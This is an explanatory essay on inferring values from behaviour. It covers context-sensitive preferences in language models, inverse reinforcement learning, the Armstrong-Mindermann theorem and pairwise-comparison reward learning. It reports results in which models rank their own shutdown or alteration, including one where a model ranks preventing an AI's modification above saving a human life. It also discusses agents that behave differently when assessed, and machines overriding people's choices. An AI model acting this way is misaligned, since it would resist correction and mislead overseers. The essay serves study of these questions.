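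In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. Changing the setting made a statistically significant difference in 37% of the tests. About 5% would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to check for other causes. For that model, changing the setting also made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% when they only reworded the question and 5% when they changed the randomness of the model's output. Each of the five models also favored richer countries more under the bare question than it did on average across settings, so answers to the bare question were not typical.

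The second experiment repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes in six categories. The overall order of the outcomes was similar in every setting, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings (1 means identical order). Saving lives generally ranked above receiving money, which ranked above going into debt, and catastrophes such as nuclear war hardly changed position.

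The correlation can be this high even if outcomes move a lot within their categories. Suppose 50 outcomes fall into five categories of ten, with every outcome in one category ranked above every outcome in the next. If the order within every category reversed completely, the correlation across all 50 would still be 0.92. The next table shows how much each category moved. Its last column gives the correlation within the category between the two settings that agreed least, averaged over the five models.

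| Category | Average change in rank, out of 50 | Significant changes | Lowest correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals saved | 3.1 | 34% | 0.83 |
| Human lives, by region | 2.9 | 24% | 0.71 |
| The model's own shutdown or alteration | 2.7 | 22% | 0.84 |
| AI systems gaining resources | 2.7 | 19% | 0.92 |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% | 0.86 |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% | 0.92 |

About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings, but there were ten pairs to compare, and the average change was only two or three places. Some outcomes still moved past outcomes from a different category. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three settings it did so for none. A comparison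 that matters for safety can therefore reverse between settings even when the overall ordering stays broadly the same.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates between outcomes typically shifted by a factor of 2.47 across the five settings. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one fitted utility by the other in each setting, then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The 2.47 is the average of the five models' medians, which ranged from 1.69 for the smallest Llama model to 3.68 for Claude. The typical shift between just two settings was smaller, at 1.55.

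These ratios differ from the exchange rates discussed so far. Suppose gaining $1 million has a utility of 2, every tenfold increase in the sum adds 1, and saving a life has a utility of 4. The life then has twice the utility of $1 million, but the model would trade it for $100 million, not $2 million. The ratios also depend on the outcome "no change", to which the researchers assign a utility of zero in each setting. If a setting made "no change" less attractive by 1 and altered nothing else, utilities of 4 and 2 would become 5 and 3, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.67. The shift of 2.47 is good evidence that the fitted numbers depend on the setting, but it doesn't mean that the number of lives a model would trade for another changes by that factor.

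It is also unclear whether the models' values changed or only their predictions about what text was wanted. A ghostwriter with settled opinions will write different arguments for a newspaper than for Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues leave this question open and point out that, under either explanation, a safety test in one setting is weak evidence about another. That is right for anyone who relies on the model's text. But an observer who wants to know the model's own preference ordering, if it has one, needs to know which explanation is correct.

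### Weights in medical decisions

A setting can change fitted weights even when it adds no new facts. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked the models how likely the illness was, because models with different values can make the same decision if their beliefs also differ. They then estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

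Suppose a model assigns a loss of 4 to a missed illness, 1 to a false alarm and ½ to a deferral. If the chance of illness is p, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p and ruling it out has an expected loss of 4p. A model that minimizes expected loss will rule the illness out when p is below 12.5%, diagnose it when p is above 50%, and defer in between. An observer who knows the model's probabilities can calculate the ratios of the losses from these two thresholds.

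The costs that models stated predicted their decisions poorly. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a general statement of its costs matched 24% of its decisions, fewer than guessing among three options would, while the fitted costs matched 82%. Yamin and colleagues estimated the fitted costs from the same decisions, which gives those costs an advantage, but so wide a gap is hard to attribute to that alone. The gap was much smaller for Llama 4 Scout, whose stated costs for particular cases matched 60% of its decisions, compared with 61% for the fitted costs.

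The researchers next added a probability to the prompt, which in one version was the model's own estimate from an earlier, separate conversation. The models then deferred less, as though they had become more averse to deferring, although they had learned nothing new about the patient. Their decisions in this setting were also more consistent, and the fitted weights matched between 85% and 100% of them. The weights therefore described decisions in each setting fairly well, but an observer could not apply the weights from one setting to the other.

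### Reversals in human judgment

Landy and colleagues found reversals in people's moral judgments of two acts. One was killing a person directly and saving many others, and the other was killing a person indirectly and saving only a few. Participants judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated the acts separately, but better when they saw both together. The same reversal occurred when each participant made both kinds of judgment, so it was not just a difference between groups.

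Another reversal involved a matching task, in which respondents fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, explain the method and apply it to cancer care. In an invented example, a painful treatment saves 60 patients in 100 and a gentler one saves 50. A respondent who chooses the gentler treatment implies that ten extra lives do not make up for the pain. But when asked how many the painful treatment would have to save to be equally ethical, the same respondent says 55. That answer implies that five extra lives make up for the pain, so the painful treatment, which saves ten more, is better.

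In three studies with 500 participants, Lemli and Landy found that people gave more weight to survival in matching than in choosing or rating. They also gave it more weight when they saw the treatments together than one after another. One explanation is that matching forces people to compare numbers, while choosing and rating draw attention to features that provoke emotion. Whatever the cause, an observer who uses matching will infer a different exchange rate than one who uses choices.

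Choices can also reverse when the question stays the same and only a third option changes. Hao and Lewis (2024), in *Ethical choice reversals*, asked 51 students to choose among rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B had a 30% chance of saving 33. On average the plans save almost the same number, 10 and 9.9. The third plan was a decoy, clearly worse than one of the other two:

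- With a decoy near A, the third plan had a 40% chance of saving 22 people.
- With a decoy near B, it had a 25% chance of saving 33 people.

Nobody has a reason to choose either decoy, and a person with a strict ranking of A and B should choose the same plan both times, as students usually did. In the versions where the decoy was worse on only one feature, as here, 84% of switches between A and B were towards the plan that the decoy made look better. Random wavering between two nearly equal plans would give about 50%. In control questions where the decoy was worse than both plans, the figure was 33%, too uncertain to distinguish from 50%.

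These choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between A and B should not depend on a third option that the agent rejects. Someone who takes A in the first question and B in the second has revealed that each is at least as good as the other. Indifference would fit both choices but would not explain why people switch toward the option the decoy favors.

### When two options count as the same

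The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that no pattern of choices is inconsistent by itself. Two choices, unlike the statements "it is raining" and "it is not raining", conflict only given some account of what the chooser is trying to do.

In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes nothing if the fruit basket holds one apple, because she thinks it rude to take the last one, but takes an apple if it holds two. The second apple reverses her choice between an apple and nothing, much as a decoy reverses a choice between rescue plans, yet she follows the same rule of good manners both times. In another example, a person accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the offer were tea or cocaine, because he would learn something about his host from the extra option.

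An observer can fit the guest's choices to one ordering by describing the options more finely. She prefers taking an apple to taking none when another would remain, and she prefers taking none to taking the last one. But finer descriptions can make anyone's choices fit an ordering. Suppose the rescue plans are labeled A₁ and B₁ when the decoy is near A, and A₂ and B₂ when it is near B. A student who chooses A₁ over B₁ and B₂ over A₂ is consistent, because no option appears in both questions. Six of the 24 strict orderings of these four options fit her answers, and six would fit any other pair of answers.

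If the whole setting counts as part of every option, no choices can fail the test, just as none could if each frame of the war dilemma could have its own utility function. An observer also cannot use an ordering of options described this finely to predict choices in a setting the observer has not seen, such as whether the student would choose A or B without the decoy. If the setting does not count, choices can fail the test, and those of many people and models do. These people and models have no single ordering of the plainly described options that they follow in every setting.

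The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for choosing between these descriptions in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Two options count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains because staying at home would be cowardly, so his preferences seem to form a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different option from staying at home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's rule, this reply succeeds only if the cowardice makes it rational for him to prefer one to the other.

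The rule gives transitivity some content, but to apply it the observer must judge what an agent can rationally care about. An observer who thinks rationality places no limits on preferences must accept every redescription, however trivial, so transitivity rules out nothing. The observer cannot use the agent's verdicts to decide what it can rationally care about, because whether those verdicts conflict depends on the answer.

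Broome's rule treats rescue plan A as the same option in both questions. A 40% chance of saving 25 people is no better when a worse plan is listed beside it, so the decoy exposes a real inconsistency. In the war dilemma, by contrast, the fact that soldiers volunteered is a plausible reason to accept more harm to them. Guzmán and colleagues allow preference orders to vary with context but not with incentives, and Broome's rule gives a way to decide which changes of context should count. For example, repeating a model's own estimate of the chance of illness back to it gives it no reason to treat a deferral as worse.

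The writing tasks are harder to classify because a model could be either ranking outcomes or choosing which claim to put in an essay. The audience for a school essay may well be a reason to choose a different claim, but it is no reason to change how one life saved ranks against another. The instructions in the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues can be interpreted either way, so the reversals alone do not show that a model's ranking of outcomes is inconsistent.

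An observer who counts the setting as part of the option can still predict a model's choices if the setting affects them in a regular way. One could test this by fitting the model's utilities in four writing tasks and predicting its choices in the fifth. Given how similar the overall orders were, the observer would probably be right to predict that the model ranks saving a life above receiving money. Predictions about which region's lives it ranks first would be less reliable.

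## An agent whose whole behaviour is known

An observer who could predict an agent's choice in every possible setting would learn nothing from another experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even this observer could not work out the agent's values without assuming something about how rational the agent is.

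The model of the agent has two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the agent values it. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, which is the complete list of what the agent does in each situation. The planner covers everything that affects how the agent's values become actions, including foresight, habit, bias and error. The observer sees only the policy and has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

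Whatever the agent's policy, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces it, because the planner can ignore the rewards and always output that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. It means that behaviour alone does not rule out any values.

### Five accounts of one agent

Suppose Mara, the clinic manager, now makes mistakes and will only ever face two dilemmas. In the first, a patient asks about a bad prognosis, and she can tell the truth or a comforting lie. In the second, a colleague has made a harmful error, and she can report it or conceal it. Mara tells the patient the truth and conceals the error. Those two choices are her whole policy, and all five accounts in the table fit it.

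| Account | Truth | Lie | Report | Conceal | How Mara chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest but timid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | takes the higher value, unless that means confronting a colleague |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | tells the truth and conceals the error, whatever she values |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | takes the higher value |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | takes the lower value |
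| Honest but timid, reversed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | takes the lower value, unless that means confronting a colleague |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts degenerate. In the indifferent account, the planner contains the whole policy and the values are blank. In the greedy account, the values copy the policy, with 1 for whatever Mara does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest value. The anti-greedy account reverses the sign of those values, and its planner picks the action with the lowest value.

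With only two dilemmas, the greedy account looks sensible, since Mara might well value honesty towards patients and loyalty towards colleagues. But it becomes absurd when applied to her whole life. If she misreads a label and gives a patient the wrong pills, the account implies that she values giving patients the wrong pills.

Any account can be reversed, as in the last row, by changing the sign of every value and making the planner treat high values as low ones. The reversed account gives the same policy.

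A machine built to help Mara could not rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the value lost compared with the best available policy. Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. In a single dilemma with values of 1 and −1, a machine that commits to either action risks a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average, and no other method guarantees a smaller average loss.

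### What a preference for simplicity can and cannot do

Theorems like this one, known as no-free-lunch theorems, usually lose their force once the observer prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that here they do not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has three steps:

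1. A program for any planner and reward function that fit becomes a program for the policy once somebody adds a short instruction to apply the planner to the rewards. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" and "take the highest number".
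3. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.

If the simplest pair that fits the behaviour takes a million bits to describe and these conversions add at most 200, every degenerate pair can be described in at most 1,000,200 bits. Reversing an account also adds only a few instructions, so a set of values and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

"About equally" allows small differences in length. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an account's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes one account roughly a thousand times as likely as the other. But a difference that small can depend on the programming language, and the choice of language is one of two places where the argument is only semi-formal. Somebody could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the intended pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Lengths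 in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions add few bits, and they rely on intuition for how many count as few. This is a mild restriction, since ordinary languages can express "take the highest number" in a line or two.

The other informal step is the claim that the account people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality. They have no formal definition of this, and they point out that having one would probably already solve the problem, so they state the claim as a conjecture and support it with evidence. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect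 seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include the size of every such bias for every kind of decision.

The conjecture may be wrong. The shortest description of the planets' movements is a few laws and some starting positions, not a list of each planet's position every night. Similarly, the shortest description of a person's policy might consist of that person's values and way of reasoning. The intended account would then be about as simple as the policy, but so would the degenerate accounts and the reversed one. Simplicity would no longer be a reason to reject the intended account, but it wouldn't be a reason to prefer it to the others.

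Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the values favors the indifferent account, whose values are all zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favors the greedy one. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs but still allows mixtures, such as an agent that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

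Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what the agent is likely to value, or about what counts as a mistake, which observing behaviour cannot supply. One example is "Fear of confrontation is a weakness and not a value". This assumption favours the honest-but-timid account of Mara over the greedy one, and her two choices are not evidence for or against it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few simple assumptions of this kind would let an observer infer the rest from data.

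### When the observer knows how the agent plans

The problem is much milder if the observer knows the planner. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour in tasks where each action affects later situations. Most assume that the agent maximizes its total reward, perhaps with a known amount of noise.

Some ambiguity remains. The zero point and unit of the rewards are still arbitrary, which is harmless, but potential-based shaping can do more damage. It replaces the reward R with

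R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s).

Here s is the current situation, a the action and s′ the next situation. The discount factor γ is how much the agent cares about the next period relative to this one, E averages over the situations that might come next, and h can assign any number to each situation. In effect, the agent receives a bonus for entering a situation and loses it on leaving. Over any course of action, the bonuses and losses cancel except for the h of the starting situation. That term is the same for every course of action, so the agent's choices stay the same.

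Suppose Mara gives next week half the weight of this week, so γ is ½. She can promise to cover a colleague's shift next week, or decline. If she promises, she can then keep her promise or break it. Setting h to 8 while a promise is outstanding, and to 0 otherwise, turns the first column of rewards into the second.

| Action | Values keeping promises | Values making promises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decline | 3 | 3 |
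| Make the promise | 0 | 4 |
| Keep it | 8 | 0 |
| Break it | 0 | −8 |

Making and keeping the promise is worth 0 + ½ × 8 = 4 in the first column and 4 + ½ × 0 = 4 in the second. In both columns, declining is worth 3, and making the promise and breaking it is worth 0. Mara makes and keeps the promise in both, although in the first she cares about keeping her word, while in the second she enjoys giving her word and keeps it only because breaking it would be worse.

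Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, for agents with a known amount of noise, two reward functions produce the same behaviour in an environment exactly when they differ by shaping. More data from that environment therefore cannot tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous situations and actions, and adds that the rewards can also differ freely in situations the agent never reaches.

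An observer can tell whether Mara values keeping promises or making them by watching her in another environment. Suppose that in a second clinic, half of all colleagues turn out not to need cover and release her from her promise. If she values keeping promises, making one is now worth only ½ × ½ × 8 = 2, so she declines. If she values making promises, it is still worth 4, so she promises. The observer would learn nothing if the first clinic moved to a new building, because every promise would still fall due.

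*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that two environments are enough if they differ sufficiently in how actions lead to new situations. Its method picks the environment in which the agent's next demonstration will be most informative, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the choice of environment matters even with two simple grid worlds. Rewards learned in one grid transferred to both, while teaching only in the other left an ambiguity that could cause failures in the first.

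Econometricians often remove the ambiguity by assuming a value for one action in each situation, which Kang calls an anchor. An observer who sets declining at 3 and breaking a promise at 0 gets the first column of the table, and one who sets declining at 3 and keeping a promise at 0 gets the second. Both columns fit the first clinic perfectly but give opposite forecasts for the second clinic, so the observer needs a good reason for choosing a particular anchor.

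An observer can answer some questions without an anchor. For example, promising and keeping the promise beats declining by 1 in both columns. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that, within one environment, an observer can make such comparisons between courses of action by replacing each action's unknown reward with the logarithm of that action's observed probability.

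All of these results depend on a fairly precise assumption about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average losses from bad choices shrink towards zero, the agent's behaviour reveals its favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how it ranks the others. If the observer instead assumes that the agent's probability of choosing an action rises with the action's value in a fixed way, the observer can estimate the whole reward function.

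A precise assumption can also be wrong. Villin and colleagues show that this adds only a limited error to their method, in proportion to how far the agent falls short of the best policy. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of the agent's behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. It also cites work by Hong and colleagues in which arbitrarily small errors in the model could cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards.

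If the observer knows nothing about the planner, watching Mara in more environments does not help. Each new environment only adds situations to her policy, and the observer can rebuild all five accounts to fit the longer policy. Even if she concealed her colleagues' errors in every clinic in the country, she could be doing so out of loyalty or out of fear.

### Attention and default answers

The same problem affects the comparisons that developers use to train language models. People see two answers and pick the better one, and developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the log-odds of each choice as a difference in value. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two more quantities:

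log-odds of choosing x over y = default + attention × (value of x − value of y).

The default is a pull towards one answer regardless of its value, for instance because it comes first or has a familiar format. Attention, which is never negative, determines how strongly the difference in value affects the choice. Suppose people choose x over y 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Each row of the table is consistent with that rate.

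| Default | Attention | Value of x minus value of y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, people pay full attention and think y is better, but they still choose x most of the time because of the default. Xing proves that, for any number of comparisons, some set of defaults reproduces all the choice frequencies, whatever the values and levels of attention. Limiting the planner to two numbers per comparison is therefore not enough to identify people's values, or even which of two answers they think is better.

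Without defaults, every majority favors the better answer, but a developer who wrongly assumes that attention is even can still be misled. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0. With the numbers scaled to a realistic size, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. All three majorities are correct, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

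Experiments can remove some defaults. If the default of 2 in the table comes from x being first, swapping the answers turns it against x, and the log-odds of choosing x fall from 1 to −3. The average of the two is −1, the true difference in value. Swapping does not remove a default that comes from the answer itself rather than its position, such as a liking for a confident tone. The observer would also need a normative assumption to decide whether that liking is a bias or something people value.

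Assuming that people spend their attention sensibly narrows the possibilities further. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers agents that weigh the cost of gathering information against its benefits. Their choices in several environments yield a list of inequalities, like those in Afriat's theorem. Any utility function and attention cost that satisfy these inequalities fit the choices, so the choices only partially identify the agent's values.

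### Predicting an agent and acting for it

For a behaviourist, accounts that predict the same choices are interchangeable. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post on the theorem, compares them to general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. A physicist could calculate with either theory, and someone who only wants to forecast Mara's choices could likewise use any of these accounts.

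A machine that acts on her inferred values is not. If it merely imitated Mara, it would tell patients the truth and conceal colleagues' errors under any of the five accounts. A machine that maximizes her values discards her planner and uses its own, so its actions depend on which account it has adopted:

- Honest but timid: it tells the truth and reports the error.
- Greedy: it tells the truth and conceals the error.
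- Anti-greedy: it lies and reports the error.
- Honest but timid, reversed: it lies and conceals the error.

These are all the possible combinations, and the indifferent account gives the machine no guidance. Perfect knowledge of Mara's behaviour therefore does not limit what a machine might do in the name of her values. A commenter on the blog post gives two examples. A machine might infer that someone who drinks coffee every day would rather not, and help that person quit. A machine with a different theory of human error might infer that people want heroin, since those who try it want more, and that avoiding it is a mistake.

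Imitation is safer in this respect, but it has its own limits. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists infer preferences to predict the effects of untried policies and to judge whether people would be better off under them. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred consumers' preferences from the existing market and calculated that lowering the car tax and raising the petrol tax would leave most Danes better off. The calculation assumes that people buy the cars that suit them. If buyers regularly misjudged their fuel costs, the same sales would support a different conclusion about their welfare.

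Inferring values can also give a machine a reason to take decisions away from people. If it concludes that Mara is honest but timid, it can serve her values better by reporting the error for her than by letting her choose. Armstrong and Mindermann reach this conclusion about irrational people in general, and note that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

In practice no observer knows an agent's whole policy, so the difference between accounts of the agent also matters for prediction. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that behaviour does not settle what an agent believes about how things affect one another (its world model), and studies which actions an AI might take in new situations given that uncertainty.

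### Evidence beyond choices

Observers can use response times as well as choices. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information (0.0001 bits) about how much closer one bar was than the other, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times could therefore help to distinguish a near tie from a large difference that people missed.

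The experimenters had set the angles themselves, so Xing could check what a slow response meant. Nobody can check this in Mara's dilemmas, where she may hesitate because the options are close in value, because the case is complicated, or because she is afraid of what she is about to do.

An agent's internal mechanisms can reveal more about its values than its behaviour does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is even better. She calls in either case, but an observer who could read her program would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from how Bob plays.

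This narrows down the planner but doesn't determine the values. Suppose the program calls whenever the cards make a win likely. Alice may want to win, or she may want to lose and always pick the worse action for her own purposes. To rule out the second possibility, the observer has to assume that agents don't systematically defeat their own aims. The observer also has to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. Experiments on the program can help check this, for example by altering the variable and watching whether the decision to call changes.

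Stated reasons work in much the same way. If Mara says she wishes she had reported the error, and she is sincere, that supports the honest-but-timid account. Formally, the observer could count her remarks and hesitations as part of her behaviour, and then, for any set of values, some planner would produce them. They are evidence of her values only if the observer assumes something about how they relate to those values, such as that people are usually sincere when they admit a fault. But such an assumption is easier to defend than one about exactly how rational Mara is, and independent kinds of evidence can support one another.

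Some agents answer differently when they believe somebody is assessing them. Each dilemma then has two versions, one with an assessor and one without, and an observer who only gives tests sees half of the agent's policy. Seeing both halves would reveal the difference but not the reason for it. If Mara reports errors only when an inspector is present, the inspector may give her the courage to act on her values or frighten her into acting against them. The 2026 experiments by Trhlik and colleagues on writing tasks and by Wang and colleagues on unwelcome questions suggest that language models are sensitive to purpose and audience. But neither group varied whether the models believed they were being tested, so the results are only indirect evidence about assessment.

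### Agreement about other people's mistakes

People seem to solve this problem every day. When a drunken guest knocks over a dresser, nobody concludes that he wanted to. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, another discussion of the theorem, grants that it usually seems obvious what other people want. Schwarzer and colleagues cite experiments in which people had little trouble allowing for each other's errors.

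Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so if people agree, they must share normative assumptions that they did not get by observing behaviour. That makes the practical problem look less hopeless, since a machine could adopt the same assumptions. The argument does not show that the assumptions are true or would suit an agent very unlike a human.

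The agreement is also incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Moral dilemmas are probably among the harder cases. Everyone can see that the guest didn't mean to break the furniture, but Mara's colleagues might argue for years about whether she acted out of loyalty or cowardice.

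Schwarzer and colleagues show how a machine could learn such assumptions without anyone writing them down. They train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, and the model learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, even when the behaviour is clumsy. It scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark of imperfect behaviour. The method requires new behaviour to be of the same kind as the training examples, and someone must know the true rewards for those examples. When a robot arm reaches for a target, the experimenter knows the rewards because he or she chose the target. For dilemmas like Mara's, the rewards in the training examples would have to come from people's judgments about what she values, and the model would learn whatever those people assume about loyalty and fear.

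## Trolley and kidney rules learned from forced comparisons

Developers who turn people's verdicts into a decision rule usually assume that people score both options on one scale and choose the higher score, but sometimes make mistakes. Respondents see many pairs, such as two groups in a trolley's path or two patients who need the same kidney, and must choose one from each pair. The developer fits a Bradley-Terry or similar model to the choices and uses the fitted model to decide new cases. Noothigattu and colleagues did this for self-driving cars in 2018, Lee and colleagues for food donations in 2019, and Freedman and colleagues for breaking ties in kidney exchanges in 2020.

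Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si question the assumption of a single scale in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a respondent holds several priorities with different weights, and each priority ranks whole rules. A rule specifies a decision for every possible case. One priority might favor rules that save the most people, and another rules that spread harm fairly. The respondent answers questions about single cases, but some of what she cares about only shows up across many cases.

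### Priorities about the whole rule

A priority is perfectly separable if a decision in one case makes the same difference to it however the rule decides the others. Saving the most people is an example, since sparing the larger group is the same size of improvement whatever happens in other cases. A priority is inseparable if the option it favors in one case depends on how the rule decides the others.

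Suppose a rule has to settle two equally likely cases. In each, a trolley will hit one person, from either the north or the south side of a town. A respondent wants each side to bear half of the harm, so she scores a rule by

−(north's share − ½)² − (south's share − ½)².

A rule that hits one person from each side scores 0, and a rule that hits the same side twice scores −½. The table shows the choice that follows from this priority in the first case.

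| Decision in the second case | Score if the first trolley hits north | Score if it hits south | Better decision in the first case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hit north | −½ | 0 | hit south |
| Hit south | 0 | −½ | hit north |

Flanigan and Si assume that a respondent asked about the first case alone considers every way the rule might decide the other cases and combines the results without favoring any of them, for example by averaging. Here hitting north is better by ½ in one row and worse by ½ in the other, so the average is zero. Her wish for proportional harm therefore has no effect on her answer, which depends on whatever else she cares about. The same is true of the second case. With a hundred equally likely cases of this kind, the effects would still cancel, because every way of deciding the other 99 can be paired with one that swaps north and south.

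Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable if it favors each option by the same amount under exactly half of the possible rules, as it does here. They prove that single-case comparisons cannot identify the weight of such a priority, however many answers the observer collects. Any weight of at least zero and less than one fits the answers equally well. Someone who gives proportional harm 90% of the weight and her family 10% will give the same answers as someone who cares only about family, except that she may make more mistakes. The observer cannot infer the weight from the extra mistakes, because a larger noise scale would also explain them.

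A developer can therefore fit the answers perfectly and end up with a rule that the respondent would hate. In one example, a rule gives each of two goods to either the respondent's relative or a stranger. The respondent puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on family. The standard model finds only the family priority, so it gives both goods to the relative. By her own weights, this rule scores 0.1, while giving one good to each person scores 0.95.

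Proportionality, equality and the equal treatment of comparable people can all be perfectly inseparable, but the proofs use very small examples like the two trolleys. Flanigan and Si prove a weaker result for larger problems. When a rule allocates goods among at least three people, under mild conditions, equality is inseparable in every comparison, but it may support one option more strongly than the other. If it does, the answers could still contain some trace of it.

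The result also depends on respondents treating all the possible backgrounds alike. Somebody who had just read that the last three trolleys all hit northerners might choose to hit a southerner to make the harm more proportional. An observer who didn't know what she had read could mistake this for a dislike of southerners.

### Priorities that the fitted model misreads

Other inseparable priorities do affect single verdicts, and a model that assumes separability leads us to misinterpret those verdicts. Suppose 60% of the town lives on the north side, and the respondent thinks the north should therefore bear 60% of the harm. With two cases, the closest possible split is one person hit on each side. If the other trolley hits south, hitting north in this case improves her score by 0.70. If the other trolley hits north, hitting south improves it by 0.30. Averaged over the two possibilities, hitting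 north scores 0.20 higher, so she leans towards hitting north in both cases.

Under the standard model, her answers imply that she wants trolleys to hit northerners, and the resulting rule sends every trolley north. The rule fits her answers exactly, yet it gives the north 100% of the harm when she wanted 60%. More cases would not help, because a respondent who averages in this way would still choose the north in every one of a hundred cases.

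When an inseparable priority combines with others, the answers may fit no separable model and can even form cycles. Some answers that look incoherent may therefore come from a coherent view about the whole rule.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning the descriptions into utility functions, and then estimating weights from comparisons. If the utility function included the respondent's concern for proportional harm, an observer could interpret her northern answers correctly. This method depends on translating her words accurately, and it still would not reveal the weight of a perfectly inseparable priority. To learn that weight, the observer has to ask about several cases together. For example, asking whether two trolleys should hit two northerners or one person from each side would reveal the wish for equal shares, which no number of single-case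 questions can do.

### Conflict, indifference and forced answers

Even when every priority is separable, a respondent may be unable to choose, either because she is indifferent or because she is conflicted. She may not care whether a trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but she may care enormously whether it hits her mother or a thousand strangers and still have no answer. Flanigan and Si distinguish these cases by adding up the considerations on each side separately. Both totals are small when she is indifferent, and large and close together when she is conflicted. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

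| Choice | Total for the first option | Total for the second | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spare the sandwich or the bag | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Spare the mother or the strangers | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

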